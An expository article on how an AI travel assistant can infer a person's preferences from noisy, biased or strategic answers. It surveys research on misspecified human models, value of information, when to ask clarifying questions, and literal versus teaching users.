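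In simulations by Zhang and colleagues, the estimated preferences predicted up to 98% of new choices, but only after at least 150 questions. The simulated person answered according to a known set of preferences, so the result doesn't show how well the method handles human mistakes. For a traveller who will answer five or ten questions, the Bayesian approach with a lapse rate makes better use of each answer. The worst-case approach is more attractive when a bad choice would have serious consequences and the agent has no good basis for estimating how often the person makes mistakes.

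## When the model of the person is wrong

A lapse rate helps the agent cope with stray taps, but not with a person who makes the same mistake every time. Suppose a traveller thinks only about the fare when booking, so they keep choosing a cheap flight with a long layover and regretting it at the airport. They value the saving at 2 and avoiding the layover at 4, so the direct flight is better for them by 2.

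The agent has two hypotheses, that layovers lower the traveller's utility by 4 and that the traveller doesn't mind them. It assumes Bradley–Terry answers with β = 1, so it expects someone who minds layovers to pick the cheap flight 12% of the time and someone who doesn't to pick it 88% of the time. After the traveller books the cheap flight five times, the agent's probability that they don't mind layovers rises from 0.50 to above 0.999, even if it allows for a 20% lapse rate.

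This is misspecification, a mismatch between the agent's answer model and how the person answers. The true explanation, that the traveller minds layovers but forgets them while booking, is not among the agent's hypotheses, so no number of bookings can lead the agent to it. *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics* (2006) proves that in such cases the posterior concentrates on whichever available hypothesis best predicts the data. That hypothesis can still be badly wrong about what the person wants.

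Suppose the agent adds the true explanation as a third hypothesis and treats all three as equally likely at first. Five cheap bookings then leave "doesn't mind" and "minds but forgets" with a probability of about 0.50 each. The agent should be unsure, because both kinds of traveller book the same flights.

Procrastination can also mislead a model of someone's preferences. In *Model Mis-specification and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017), an essay on inferring goals from behaviour, Steinhardt and Evans simulate Alice, who has nine days to write a paper and leaves it until the last. One model assumes that Alice chooses well apart from random noise. After she has waited six days, it assigns a high probability to her caring less about finishing the paper than about the tedium of writing it. When she finishes on the final day, the estimate jumps back to roughly where it started, because the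 model can explain the whole sequence only as noise. A model that also allows for Alice discounting the future never assigns a high probability to her not caring.

### Inferring the bias along with the preference

*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) estimates people's preferences and biases together. Its main example is hyperbolic discounting, in which a reward d days away might count for 1/(1 + d) of its value. Someone who discounts like this takes $100 today over $110 tomorrow, but prefers $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days. When the thirtieth day comes, they change their mind and take the $100.

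In the simulation, a person walks through a small town to find lunch. On three outings they end up at a doughnut shop twice and at a vegetarian café once. A model without discounting infers that they prefer doughnuts. But on one outing they take the shortest route to the café, pass the doughnut shop on the way and go in, as we would expect of someone who gives in to temptation. The model that allows for this gives a probability of 0.59 that they prefer the café.

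That is only slightly better than even, which seems about right after three lunches. People reason similarly. After seeing the walker go to the café twice, 120 participants rated temptation as the most plausible explanation for the detour. The travel assistant may have similar evidence if the traveller searches for direct flights and then books a flight with a layover.

This approach has a limit even with unlimited data. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) proves that the behaviour of hyperbolic discounters generally doesn't reveal enough about their preferences to work out what would be best for them.

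### Why behaviour alone can't settle it

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that the difficulty goes well beyond discounting. They describe a person as a goal R and a planner p, which turns the goal into behaviour and includes all the person's skills and biases. To make the task as easy as they can, they assume that the observer already knows what the person would do in every situation and only has to work out which goal and planner produced that behaviour.

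1. Every goal fits the behaviour. Whatever the goal, some planner turns it into exactly what the person does, if only a planner that ignores the goal.
2. The opposite goal fits too, even with a planner that does respond to goals. Let −p be the planner that treats every goal as p would treat its opposite. Then −p with the goal −R behaves exactly like p with the goal R. A traveller who wants low fares and always chooses well is indistinguishable from one who wants high fares and gets every choice wrong.
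3. The observer might therefore prefer simple explanations, a principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the goal and planner. Reversing both takes only a few extra characters, so R and −R are about equally simple.
4. Some absurd explanations are about as simple as an explanation can be. Perhaps the person wants nothing and just happens to behave this way, or wants only to do whatever they do at each moment. These take little more than a description of the behaviour, and any explanation must contain enough information to reproduce that behaviour.
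5. The true explanation is probably longer, because it has to specify each bias in detail, such as how far an irrelevant number shifts what someone will pay for chocolate or for wine. If so, Occam's razor favours the absurd explanations over the true one.

The second step is easy to see in the Bradley–Terry formula, where reversing the signs of both β and the utility gap leaves every probability the same. The travel assistant therefore could not have learned the sign of β from the traveller's choices. Instead, it assumes that β is positive, which means that people pick better options more often than worse ones.

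The first four steps rest on proofs, though the claims about simplicity require a programming language in which operations such as reversing a sign are short to write. The fifth is a conjecture, which Armstrong and Mindermann support partly by pointing out that people disagree about which choices are irrational. Even without the conjecture, simplicity alone isn't enough to distinguish R from −R.

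The result assumes that the observer sees only behaviour and will consider any planner. What people say is also behaviour, so "I hated that layover" helps the agent only if it assumes that such remarks tend to be true. Armstrong and Mindermann call assumptions like this normative, and argue that people must share many of them because they often agree about when someone is being irrational. The agent could assume that complaints after a trip are a better guide to how much the traveller dislikes layovers than choices made while booking. That assumption is reasonable, but it is partly a judgment about which of the traveller's reactions should count.

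*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) considers people who are still working out how to get what they want. If the agent assumes only that they do almost as well as possible in the long run, it can learn their favourite option in each situation but not, in general, how they would rank the rest. To learn more, it needs a stronger assumption about how their mistakes depend on what they want.

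Evidence about how a person decides can also help. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker with a strong hand against Bob, who is betting confidently. She calls instead of folding. She may want the money and expect to win because of her cards, or she may want to flatter Bob by losing and expect him to win because he seems confident. If we could look inside her head and see that her decision depended on the cards and not on Bob's manner, we would conclude that she wanted the money. We would still have to know which brain signals represented the cards. The travel assistant can at least check whether the traveller opened the layover details before booking.

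### When a bias helps

Suppose the agent wants to know whether a traveller rates the inconvenience of a layover at 4 or 8, when the money saved by taking the cheaper flight with the layover is worth 2. A traveller who weighs everything correctly and never chooses by mistake takes the direct flight either way, so the agent can't learn the rating from the choice. A traveller who counts only a third of the inconvenience compares the saving with 1.3 or 2.7, and so takes the cheaper flight if the true rating is 4 and the direct flight if it is 8. If the agent knows about this bias, it can infer the true rating from one choice.

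Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, simulated eight departures from perfect rationality, including random noise, optimism and several forms of short-sightedness. In small random environments, all of them except loss aversion could make behaviour more informative than perfect rationality, if the agent knew the type and strength of the bias.

They also simulated a driver with one of four possible sets of preferences. A driver who planned far ahead merged between two other cars whatever their preferences were. One who planned less far ahead and cared enough about speed overtook by going off the road. The agent typically gave the driver's true preferences a probability of about 50% when the planning horizon was shortest. When it was longest, the probability was 25%, no better than picking one of the four sets at random.

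The advantage depends on having the right model. When Chan and colleagues had the agent assume noisy rationality instead, its conclusions could be worse than if it had ignored the behaviour and kept its prior. In many cases, knowing the type of bias but not its strength recovered much of the loss. Even an agent that assumed the wrong form of short-sightedness did better than one that assumed none.

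All of these people were simulated, because researchers can't check conclusions about real people without already knowing what those people want. Still, the results suggest that an assistant with only a roughly correct estimate of how much travellers underweight layovers will usually do better than one that treats every error of judgment as noise.

### How much a small error matters

No model of a person will be exactly right, so it matters whether a nearly correct model gives nearly correct preferences. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) prove in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* that it may not. In tasks with a continuous range of actions, a person can behave almost exactly as the model predicts in every situation, yet the error in the inferred preferences, measured as squared distance, can be more than half the largest possible error. This worst case is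 contrived, because it requires the person to depart from the model at precisely the actions that happen to be in the agent's data.

Hong and colleagues also prove that, under a condition called strong log-concavity, the expected error in the inferred preferences is at most proportional to the average error in the model of behaviour. Roughly, the condition means that as one preference grows stronger, an action that has started to become less likely can't become more likely again. The condition fails in a simple navigation task they describe, so an agent can't assume it holds.

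In their tests, the error shrank as the model improved, both with simulated biases and with a model of human play built from ten people's attempts at a moon-landing game. The mathematical guarantee is much weaker. For short-sightedness, the behavioural error is at most 2 × (number of actions) × (largest reward) × |γ − γ′| / ((1 − γ)(1 − γ′)), where γ and γ′ are the assumed and true discount factors. If these are 0.99 and 0.98, the bound is 100 times the number of actions times the largest reward, which is too loose to be reassuring.

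Skalse and Abate (2024) are more pessimistic. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, they prove that even a tiny error in the discount factor, or in the agent's model of what each action leads to, removes any guarantee that the inferred preferences are close to the true ones. Many sets of preferences produce identical behaviour under one discount factor but not under another, so an agent that is slightly wrong about the factor can infer preferences far from the true ones. They also call log-concavity an opaque condition, and object that two sets of preferences can be close by Hong and colleagues' measure and still rank all plans in opposite orders.

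The papers disagree partly because they set different standards. Skalse and Abate want a guarantee that covers every possible set of preferences, while Hong and colleagues assume that a single set fits the data best. Skalse and Abate accept that ruling out some preferences in advance could avoid part of the problem. A travel assistant already does this if it considers only a few weights on fare, duration and stops. That is a reason for some optimism, as long as those three factors cover the traveller's real concerns.

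An error in β, by contrast, is harmless in Skalse and Abate's analysis, because it only rescales the inferred utilities and leaves the order of the options unchanged. But they assume the agent has observed the person's behaviour completely, and after only five answers a wrong β can still make the agent much too confident.

### Options the person never considered

The agent can also be wrong about which options the person was choosing between. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, give the example of a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its flashy packaging makes it the only one they notice. A robot that assumes they also saw the cheaper, larger packet will conclude that they prefer flashy packaging, higher prices and fewer peanuts.

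In some cases the agent infers the opposite of the truth. Suppose a company's booking system offers an employee only two flights, one taking nine hours for $500 and the other eleven hours for $520, and the employee takes the nine-hour flight. The agent doesn't know about the eleven-hour flight and assumes that the employee turned down several shorter, cheaper ones. It then infers that the employee wants a long flight and a high fare.

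Freedman and colleagues simulated errors of this kind in simple navigation tasks. The results were worst when the robot's list of the person's options wrongly included the best option and left out some that the person did have. The average loss was then 2.06, compared with 0.23 when the list included everything the person could choose, plus some options they couldn't. A few large losses account for much of the difference, since the median loss was zero in both groups and the largest was 24.7.

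The researchers suggest erring towards a long list of assumed options. This makes the worst case less likely, but it wouldn't have helped with the peanuts, where the robot's list was already too long. The assistant can do better by recording which flights were on the traveller's screen and asking whether they looked at the others. If the traveller picks a flight that the assistant thought was unavailable, its list is wrong and it should stop relying on it.

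Mistakes about what the person knew have similar effects. Steinhardt and Evans describe someone who walks to a café that has already closed. An agent that assumes they knew it was closed may conclude that they like walking. The agent's model of the world can also be wrong. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) analyses this problem for Bradley–Terry learning and finds that it adds a separate error to the usual one from limited data.

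### Comparing rival models

Since the agent can't be sure of any one answer model, it should fit several and see how well each predicts answers that it didn't use for fitting. Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, do this with language models playing games about shared resources. Their formula for the chance of an action extends the lapse model:

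P(action) = (1 − ε) × [(1 − ω) × P(far-sighted) + ω × P(short-sighted)] + ε / n

Here n is the number of available actions, ω is the share of decisions in which the player looks only one step ahead, and the two probabilities in brackets are the chances of the action under each kind of planning. The full model also allows for discounting, imprecise choices and a habit of repeating the last action. A selfish-looking choice could come from indifference to others or from failing to look ahead, so the researchers estimate preferences and habits together.

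They split the game scenarios into four parts, fitted the model to three and tested it on the fourth, then rotated the parts. They kept repeats of a scenario in the same part so the model couldn't score well just because it had been fitted to the same scenario. The model predicted better when it allowed for imperfect decisions than when it assumed optimal planning.

The type of held-out answer also matters. In standard questionnaires, the language models gave about equal weight to their own and their partner's payoffs, but in the games they gave almost no weight to their partner's. The travel assistant should therefore test its models on real bookings as well as survey answers.

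Suppose the traveller forgets about layovers when a trip is months away, but not when it is tomorrow. The agent holds out four bookings for testing. The traveller took the cheap flight with the layover for two distant trips and the direct flight for two next-day trips. The table shows the log loss of three models, which is the average of minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to each actual choice. Lower is better, and giving each flight a probability of one half scores 0.69.

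| Answer model | Chance of the cheap flight, distant trip | Chance of the cheap flight, next-day trip | Log loss, all four bookings | Log loss, distant trips only | Flight to book |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doesn't mind layovers | 88% | 88% | 1.13 | 0.13 | Cheap |
| Minds them, but forgets distant ones | 88% | 12% | 0.13 | 0.13 | Direct |
| Minds them and never forgets | 12% | 12% | 1.13 | 2.13 | Direct |

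The forgetful model clearly fits the four bookings best. If the traveller had booked only distant trips, that model would tie with the "doesn't mind layovers" model, although the two recommend different flights. More bookings of distant trips wouldn't break the tie.

A wrong model can predict behaviour almost as well as the right one. Steinhardt and Evans describe someone who spends 99 days on a dull task to reach an important goal on day 100. A model in which this person enjoys dull tasks predicts their behaviour correctly 99% of the time. The agent should therefore give special attention to the few choices on which the models disagree, such as the next-day bookings.

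A single traveller will rarely give enough answers to fit a model with this many parts. Abels and colleagues used 500 scenarios for each game and repeated 100 of them ten times. The assistant could use data from many earlier customers to estimate how forgetful travellers usually are, and use the current traveller's answers mainly to estimate what this person wants.

The assistant then needs to check whether the models that predict about equally well recommend the same flight. If they do, it can book that flight without deciding which model is right. Otherwise, it should ask a question that avoids the suspected bias, such as "Was the six-hour layover on your last trip worth the money you saved?" If the traveller doesn't reply, the assistant can hold a fare or leave the booking to them. It should also defer to the traveller when every model predicts worse than a simple rule such as "the traveller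 will do what they did last time", even if the models all recommend the same flight, because they may all be wrong in the same way.

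## Deciding whether to ask, what to ask and when to stop

Every question takes some of the traveller's time, and the answer may be wrong or make no difference to the booking. Before asking whether last month's layover was worth it, the assistant should estimate how much it would learn from the answer and whether that would lead to a better choice of flight.

### How much an answer can tell the agent

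Information theory measures uncertainty by entropy, in bits:

H = −Σ p log₂ p

The sum runs over the possibilities, and p is the probability of each. Two equally likely goals have an entropy of 1 bit, certainty has an entropy of 0, and a belief of 0.88 against 0.12 has an entropy of 0.53. The expected information gain (EIG) of a question is the average drop in entropy that the agent expects from the answer:

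EIG = H(goal) − average over answers of H(goal, given the answer)

Before the agent first asked about the two London flights, it gave each goal a probability of 0.50. Either answer would raise the probability of one goal to 0.88, reducing the agent's uncertainty from 1 bit to 0.53 bits, so the expected gain from asking was 0.47 bits.

We can get the same number by starting from the answer:

EIG = H(answer) − average over goals of H(answer, given the goal)

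H(answer) measures how hard the answer is to predict. The average subtracted from it measures noise, which is how hard the answer would still be to predict if the agent already knew what the traveller wanted. A yes-or-no answer has an entropy of at most 1 bit. If 10% of answers are wrong, noise removes 0.47 bits and leaves at most 0.53. At most 0.28 bits remain if 20% are wrong, and at most 0.12 if 30% are. A traveller with the 20% lapse rate used earlier gets even the easiest questions wrong one time in ten, so the agent can learn at most 0.53 bits from any yes-or-no question.

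An agent that chooses questions by how unpredictable their answers are, without subtracting the noise, will ask bad questions. *BED-LLM* (Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a game of guessing a famous person. "Is this person European?" and "Does this person prefer thrash metal over death metal?" have almost equally unpredictable answers, with entropies of 0.97 and 0.89 bits. Knowing who the person is would nearly settle the first question, leaving 0.17 bits, but would hardly help with the second, leaving 0.88, so the information gains are 0.80 and 0.01 bits. Asking a traveller "Airbus or Boeing?" is similarly uninformative if they have never thought about it.

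### How much an answer is worth

Information is useful to the travel assistant only if it can lead to a better booking. The value of information measures this. Let V be the expected payoff of the best action under the agent's current belief. Then:

VoI = Σ P(answer) × V(after that answer) − V(now)

Suppose the agent gives "time matters most" a probability of 0.60 and "price matters most" 0.40. The right booking is worth 10 and the wrong one is worth 0, so booking the short flight immediately has an expected value of 6. The table shows what happens if the agent first asks which matters more.

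| | Answer is right 80% of the time | Answer is right 60% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in "time" if the traveller says "time" | 0.86 | 0.69 |
| Belief in "time" if the traveller says "price" | 0.27 | 0.50 |
| Expected payoff after asking | 8 | 6 |
| Value of information | 2 | 0 |
| Expected information gain | 0.27 bits | 0.03 bits |

With the more reliable traveller, the agent books whichever flight the answer favours and is right 80% of the time. With the less reliable one, the answer "price" only lowers the agent's belief in its original guess to 0.50, which gives the agent no reason to switch. The answer carries some information, but the agent would do equally well without it. In this example, an answer is useful only if it is more reliable than the agent's best guess.

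Nguyen-Hien and colleagues prove that, leaving aside the burden of asking, an answer never lowers the expected payoff of an agent that updates its beliefs correctly and keeps the same options. An agent with the wrong model of how people answer can do worse by asking. If it thinks answers are 80% reliable when they are 55% reliable, it will follow every answer and earn 5.5 on average, less than the 6 it would earn without asking. So the agent needs a reasonable estimate of the traveller's reliability, for example from repeated questions, before it can decide whether to ask.

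The agent should also subtract the value of the person's time. If the traveller values the time a question takes at 0.5, the 80% reliable answer, worth 2, has a net value of 1.5 and the agent should ask. If the right booking were worth only 1, the same answer would be worth 0.2, which is less than 0.5, so the agent should go ahead without asking. Asking also becomes less worthwhile as the person tires. If reliability falls from 80% to 70%, the answer in the first case is worth 1 instead of 2.

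A common alternative is to keep asking until the agent reaches a set level of confidence, such as 90%. This ignores the stakes, since 85% confidence may be enough to guess an animal but not to diagnose an illness. Dong and colleagues built a test that mixes these two tasks, awarding 1 point for the right animal and 10 for the right diagnosis. They also tested flight booking and online shopping. Calculating the value of information matched or beat the best-tuned alternatives in 18 of 20 conditions.

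The burden a question places on the user is harder to estimate than these sums suggest, partly because it depends on timing. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) cites research from 2004 and 2008 showing that badly timed interruptions affect people's work and take time to recover from. Developers can also describe the burden in words. In *LHAW* (2026), an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.5 gained more from each question when its instructions implied that the user's time was more valuable, for example by describing a busy executive whom it should not disturb.

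Expected information gain is still the better guide when the agent doesn't yet know which decisions it will face, such as when it is building a profile for years of future trips. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues show that expected information gain equals the value of information when utility is the logarithm of the probability the agent assigns to the person's true goal.

### Language models left to judge for themselves

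Models that don't explicitly calculate whether to ask sometimes ask too much. In *Ask, Relax, or Act*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2026) set models tasks such as choosing an apartment for a group when one person's ranking is incomplete. If the same apartment is best however that person would complete the ranking, the model should choose it without asking. If no apartment is best in every case, the model should ask about the missing preference. If no apartment meets both the budget and commute requirements, asking about preferences won't help, so the model should suggest relaxing a requirement.

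GPT-6-Astra made the right decision in 93% of 4,320 tasks. Most errors came in tasks where the model already had enough information to act (303 of GPT-6-Astra's 321 errors and 468 of Claude-5-Sonnet's 551). The prompt was part of the cause. In a separate set of paired tasks, GPT-6-Astra got both tasks right in 77% of pairs, and in 98% when the prompt spelled out what the response had to contain.

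In open conversation, models may ask too little. When Nguyen-Hien and colleagues gave GPT-5.4-mini ambiguous factual questions, it asked very few questions of its own at the higher levels of reasoning effort. The difference may arise because the apartment tasks state exactly what is missing and offer asking as one of four choices, whereas in conversation a model first has to notice the ambiguity.

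Models also have trouble telling which missing facts matter. The 43 planning tasks in *From Questions to Decisions* (Tang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) pair facts that change the best plan with similar facts that don't. In one task, an agent plans rides for two vehicles. The first has to be back by 10:00, which changes the best routes. The second has to be back by 10:40, which doesn't. Across four models, the agents uncovered 39–52% of the facts that mattered and 32–41% of the similar facts that didn't. An agent that worked out the best plan for each possible return time would see that it was only worth asking about the first vehicle.

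### REVOIR

REVOIR, released by Nguyen-Hien and colleagues in September 2026, makes this calculation at each turn of a conversation. They tested it on ambiguous questions.

1. A language model proposes and scores five possible intentions, such as "wants the lowest fare" or "has a meeting on arrival". REVOIR turns the scores into weights that add up to 1.
2. REVOIR drafts a response and scores it against each intention. The weighted average, minus any cost to the person, is the value of acting now.
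3. It then drafts five questions. For each one, it simulates the reply that a person with each intention would give, updates the weights, drafts a new response and scores that. The weighted average, minus the cost of reading the question and writing the reply, is the value of asking.
4. It asks the best question only if that is worth more than acting now.

The researchers also tested REVOIR on ADAPT, a simulated kitchen in which an agent prepares meals for someone with hidden preferences, such as non-dairy milk. REVOIR satisfied 56–59% of the preferences. A model fine-tuned to ask questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions. REVOIR needed no training, but its prompt included examples of other users' preferences. Without these examples, it satisfied 50–52%, about the same as an agent that always asked, while asking one-eleventh as many questions.

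The penalty for asking can explain little of why REVOIR asked so few questions, because the researchers set it close to zero. REVOIR presumably stopped when none of the replies it simulated would have improved the meal.

The ambiguous questions allowed a more direct comparison with expected information gain. For example, "Who played Santa in Miracle on 34th St?" has different answers for the 1947 and 1994 films. The researchers built a version of REVOIR that asked questions to reduce uncertainty rather than to improve the answer. With GPT-5.4-mini, that version and one that asked until it was confident enough were nearly as accurate as REVOIR, but they asked 1.3 to 2.8 times as many questions.

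All the users in these experiments were simulated. In one test, the user gave uninformative replies, such as "Just go with your best guess", to a fifth of REVOIR's requests, and REVOIR still did well. But an uninformative reply is easier to handle than a false one, and REVOIR has no error rate for wrong replies. A developer could add one by mixing some random replies into step 3.

REVOIR also looks only one question ahead, which can make it stop too soon. In the earlier example, a single 60% reliable answer was worth nothing. But if the traveller says "price", the belief is 0.50, and a second answer of the same quality would raise the expected payoff from 5 to 6. Since the traveller says "price" 48% of the time, being able to ask twice is worth 0.48. An agent that looks one step ahead misses this gain because it never asks the first question. The value of learning one fact can also depend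 on knowing others. In the task with the two vehicles, a 25-minute limit on each ride doesn't matter on its own, but it changes the best plan once the agent knows the other facts.

### When the person can correct a mistake

If the traveller can easily correct a draft booking, the draft serves as a question. REVOIR therefore simulates corrections as well as answers. In tests with a small Llama model and a generous allowance for reading and writing, it asked 5.6 questions per conversation when its response was final. When the user could correct the response, it asked 2.6 questions and received 1.3 corrections, with about the same accuracy. (With the tightest allowance, allowing corrections slightly raised the total of questions and corrections, from 1.9 to 2.2.) The version that asked until it was confident asked more questions when corrections were allowed, 9.9 instead of 3.9.

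Relying on corrections works only if people make them clearly. Tang and colleagues had 19 people play the person who knows the missing facts. After a wrong plan, 43% of their replies left out the fact needed to correct it, compared with 7% of replies from an ordinary simulated user.

A difference of this size can change whether the agent should ask first. Suppose a draft itinerary has a 60% chance of being right, and that a right itinerary is worth 10 and a wrong one nothing. Asking first always gets a correct answer but subtracts 1 from the payoff, leaving 9. If the agent acts first and is wrong, a useful correction fixes the itinerary and also subtracts 1. If the user gives useful corrections 93% of the time, acting first is worth 6 + 0.4 × 0.93 × 9, or about 9.3, so the agent should act. At 57%, acting first is worth about 8.1, so the agent should ask.

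This slightly undervalues corrections, because people may supply the missing fact on a second try. In Tang and colleagues' sessions, up to two revisions cut the share of unworkable plans from 33% to 8%. A bare "no" can also be enough to identify the right flight when there are only two to choose from, but not when there are fifty.

### When to stop

The table compares REVOIR with three other systems that choose their questions one at a time.

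| System | Which question it asks | When it stops | How it allows for noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| REVOIR, by Nguyen-Hien and colleagues | The one that most improves the expected result, after costs | No question is worth more than acting | Only through the replies its language model simulates |
| BED-LLM, by Choudhury and colleagues | The one with the highest expected information gain about the goal | After a correct guess or 20 questions, or after five questions about film tastes | The language model's probability for each answer |
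| VISTA, by Xu and colleagues | The one that should reveal most about the person's other answers | The best remaining question scores below a set fraction of the first | Answer probabilities fitted to earlier respondents |
| CAPE, by Bose and colleagues | The one that reveals most about the person's overall profile, or the one with the least certain answer | After five questions | Random errors with a bell-shaped distribution |

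BED-LLM accounts for noise when choosing a question. In the guessing game with GPT-4o, it identified 86% of celebrities, compared with 64% for a version without the noise term. It accounts for noise less carefully when processing the answers. It discards any candidate for which the answer it received had a probability below 0.2, and weights the rest equally. It also checks new candidates against every earlier answer, so a mistaken answer with a 12% chance, like the traveller's, could permanently rule out the true candidate, as with the exact assistant in the flight experiments.

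Xu, Adams and colleagues (2026), in *VISTA*, tested their stopping rule on the recorded answers of 848 British and American respondents to the World Values Survey. They measured how much the answers to the chosen questions improved predictions of a person's other answers, as a percentage of the improvement from having the full set. One question out of 131 gave 44% of that improvement, and two gave 70%. Their system stopped after 8.1 questions on average, with 93.5% of the improvement. A standard adaptive test places people on a single scale and stops when it has located them precisely enough, which can happen while their other views are still hard to predict. It stopped after 6.7 questions, with only 31% of the improvement.

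The stopping rule saved only about two questions, because the experiment had a limit of ten. Asking all ten brought no significant improvement. The rule also doesn't account for the stakes, so it would lead to as many questions before a $50 booking as before a $5,000 one.

CAPE shows that a good prior can do much of the personalizing without any questions. In *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning*, Bose, Li and colleagues (2026) scored chatbot responses from 0% (knowing nothing about the user's preferences) to 100% (knowing all of them). Responses based on average preferences scored 72–82%, depending on the subject, and asking five questions raised this to 77–87%. Choosing the questions adaptively instead of at random saved about one question per person, and most of the gain came from knowing which preferences tend to go together. These users were simulated too, and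 Bose and colleagues note that they did not test noisy or inconsistent answers from users.

A travel company with many past customers should therefore start from what similar travellers wanted. It can then set a limit of perhaps five or ten questions as a safeguard, and stop earlier if no remaining question is worth the traveller's time.

### Choosing the next step after a doubtful answer

Repeating a question is most useful when the answer was a surprise. In the example with the 80% reliable traveller, the answer "time" raises the agent's confidence in "time" to 86%. One more equally reliable answer couldn't change the booking, so the agent should go ahead. The answer "price" overturns the agent's original guess but leaves it only 73% sure of "price". Asking again would raise the expected payoff from 7.3 to 8, which is worthwhile if the burden on the traveller is less than 0.7.

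Repeating a question helps only with random slips. When the wording seems likely to have influenced the answer, as with a question about paying "extra", the agent should reword the question.

The agent should move on from a subject when no plausible answer would change the booking, or when the traveller seems to have no view. It can often replace a question about preferences with one about facts. "Do you have a meeting that morning?" may settle the choice of flight more reliably than "How important is arriving early?", because the traveller can answer it without working out a preference.

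If the agent is still unsure about something the traveller will recognise on sight, it can take a step that is easy to undo, such as holding a fare for a day or drafting an itinerary. People often leave out what the agent needs to know, so it should point to the likely problem, for example by asking, "This flight lands at 23:40. Is that too late?" But it should ask before buying a non-refundable ticket.

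## Answers meant to influence what the agent does

A traveller who knows that the assistant learns from every answer may choose answers to influence what it learns. They may turn down an acceptable flight to help the assistant learn not to suggest layovers. They may say that they care about carbon emissions to make a good impression. Or they may exaggerate to mislead the assistant and get their way at someone else's expense, like the colleague who claims that the short flight is worth 5 when it is worth 1.

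### Exaggerating in order to teach

In an assistance game, the person and the agent share a goal that only the person knows, and the best answer for both can be an exaggerated one. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show this with a person who makes two items, each a paperclip or a staple, while a robot watches. The robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each. The person might, for example, value a staple at 0.51 and a paperclip at 0.49.

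If only the person's own two items mattered, they should make two staples, worth 1.02, instead of one staple and one paperclip, worth 1. But a robot that interprets two staples literally learns only that the person prefers staples, not that the preference is slight, so it makes 90 staples, worth 45.9. If the person makes one of each, the robot concludes that they value both equally and makes 50 of each, worth 50. The person loses 0.02 on their own items and gains 4.1 on the robot's, although the robot now believes something slightly false. In the best solution, the person makes one of each whenever a paperclip is worth between about 0.45 and 0.55, given that a paperclip and a staple are together worth 1.

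Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also simulated people steering a robot around a map. Someone who acted only for immediate reward went straight to the best spot and stayed there, while someone who was teaching visited the other good spot too. The robot did better after the teaching demonstration. The researchers conclude that designers should expect experienced users to teach this way.

### Should the agent expect a teacher?

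Suppose 20% of travellers strongly dislike layovers and the rest don't mind them. The assistant offers a flight with a layover, cheap enough that accepting it is better than searching further for everyone, by 0.5 for those who dislike layovers and by 2 for the others. With β = 1, travellers who think only of this trip will reject it 38% of the time if they dislike layovers and 12% of the time if they don't.

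A traveller who expects to use the assistant for years has a reason to reject the flight anyway, losing 0.5 now to avoid many layovers later. Suppose that travellers who answer to teach the assistant reject the flight 95% of the time if they dislike layovers, and accept it 95% of the time if they don't.

A literal agent assumes that everyone thinks only of the current trip. When the traveller rejects a flight, the agent raises its probability that they dislike layovers from 0.20 to 0.44. That is still below one half, so it keeps booking layovers, even though the traveller gave up an acceptable flight to stop it from doing so.

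An agent that assumes everyone is teaching raises the same belief to 0.83 and switches to direct flights. If the traveller was thinking only of this trip, the belief should have been 0.44, so the agent is probably paying to avoid layovers that the traveller doesn't mind. It also reads too much into an acceptance, lowering its belief to 0.01 when an ordinary traveller's acceptance should lower it only to 0.15.

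The table shows how often each agent goes on to book the wrong kind of flight.

| | Traveller thinks only of this trip | Traveller is teaching |
|---|---|---|
| Agent takes answers literally | 20% | 20% |
| Agent assumes the traveller is teaching | 22% | 5% |

In *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, Milli and Dragan (2019) prove that, whenever the person and the agent share a payoff, mistaking a literal person for a teacher is at least as bad as mistaking a teacher for a literal person. The proof starts with a teacher and a literal agent, then replaces them one at a time. Replacing the teacher with a literal person can't raise the payoff, because a teacher by definition does at least as well with a literal agent as a literal person would. Then replacing the literal agent with one that expects a teacher can't raise it either, because the literal agent is already the best match for a literal person.

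This shows a designer which mistake is safer, but not which agent to build. In the travel example, the agent that expects teaching makes fewer wrong bookings overall if more than about 12% of travellers teach. But its model of how they teach has to be accurate, and Milli and Dragan's test on human data suggests this is hard to get right.

The data came from an earlier experiment in which 60 people moved through grids where each of three tile colours could be safe or carry a penalty. Some people earned points only for their own route. Others knew that a learner would see their route and that they would also earn the learner's points, so they had a reason to teach. A program then inferred which colours were safe, either by assuming that the person was teaching or by reading the route literally, as an attempt to earn points from that route alone. As the theory predicts, the program was less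 accurate when it wrongly assumed that people were teaching than when it wrongly assumed that they were not. Even for the people who were trying to teach, the literal reading was slightly more accurate, although the difference was not significant.

One reason is that people who try to teach don't all do it the same way. The teaching model described only 70% of them better than the literal model did. In simulations with this mixture, the accuracy of the program that assumed people were teaching fell to 90%. That drop is too small to explain the result, so people must also have departed from the teaching model in other ways.

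*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* argues that a robot should expect people to choose actions that teach it what they want. In its example, a person and a robot each add one block to a half-built structure. One design needs both blocks at the side, and the other needs one at the side and one on top. The person puts a block at the side, which fits both designs. Suppose the robot initially gave the first design a probability below one third. If it reads the move literally, as a building step and not a signal, that probability stays below one half, even if the robot assumes that the person never errs. A person who wants the first design therefore can't stop the robot from building the second.

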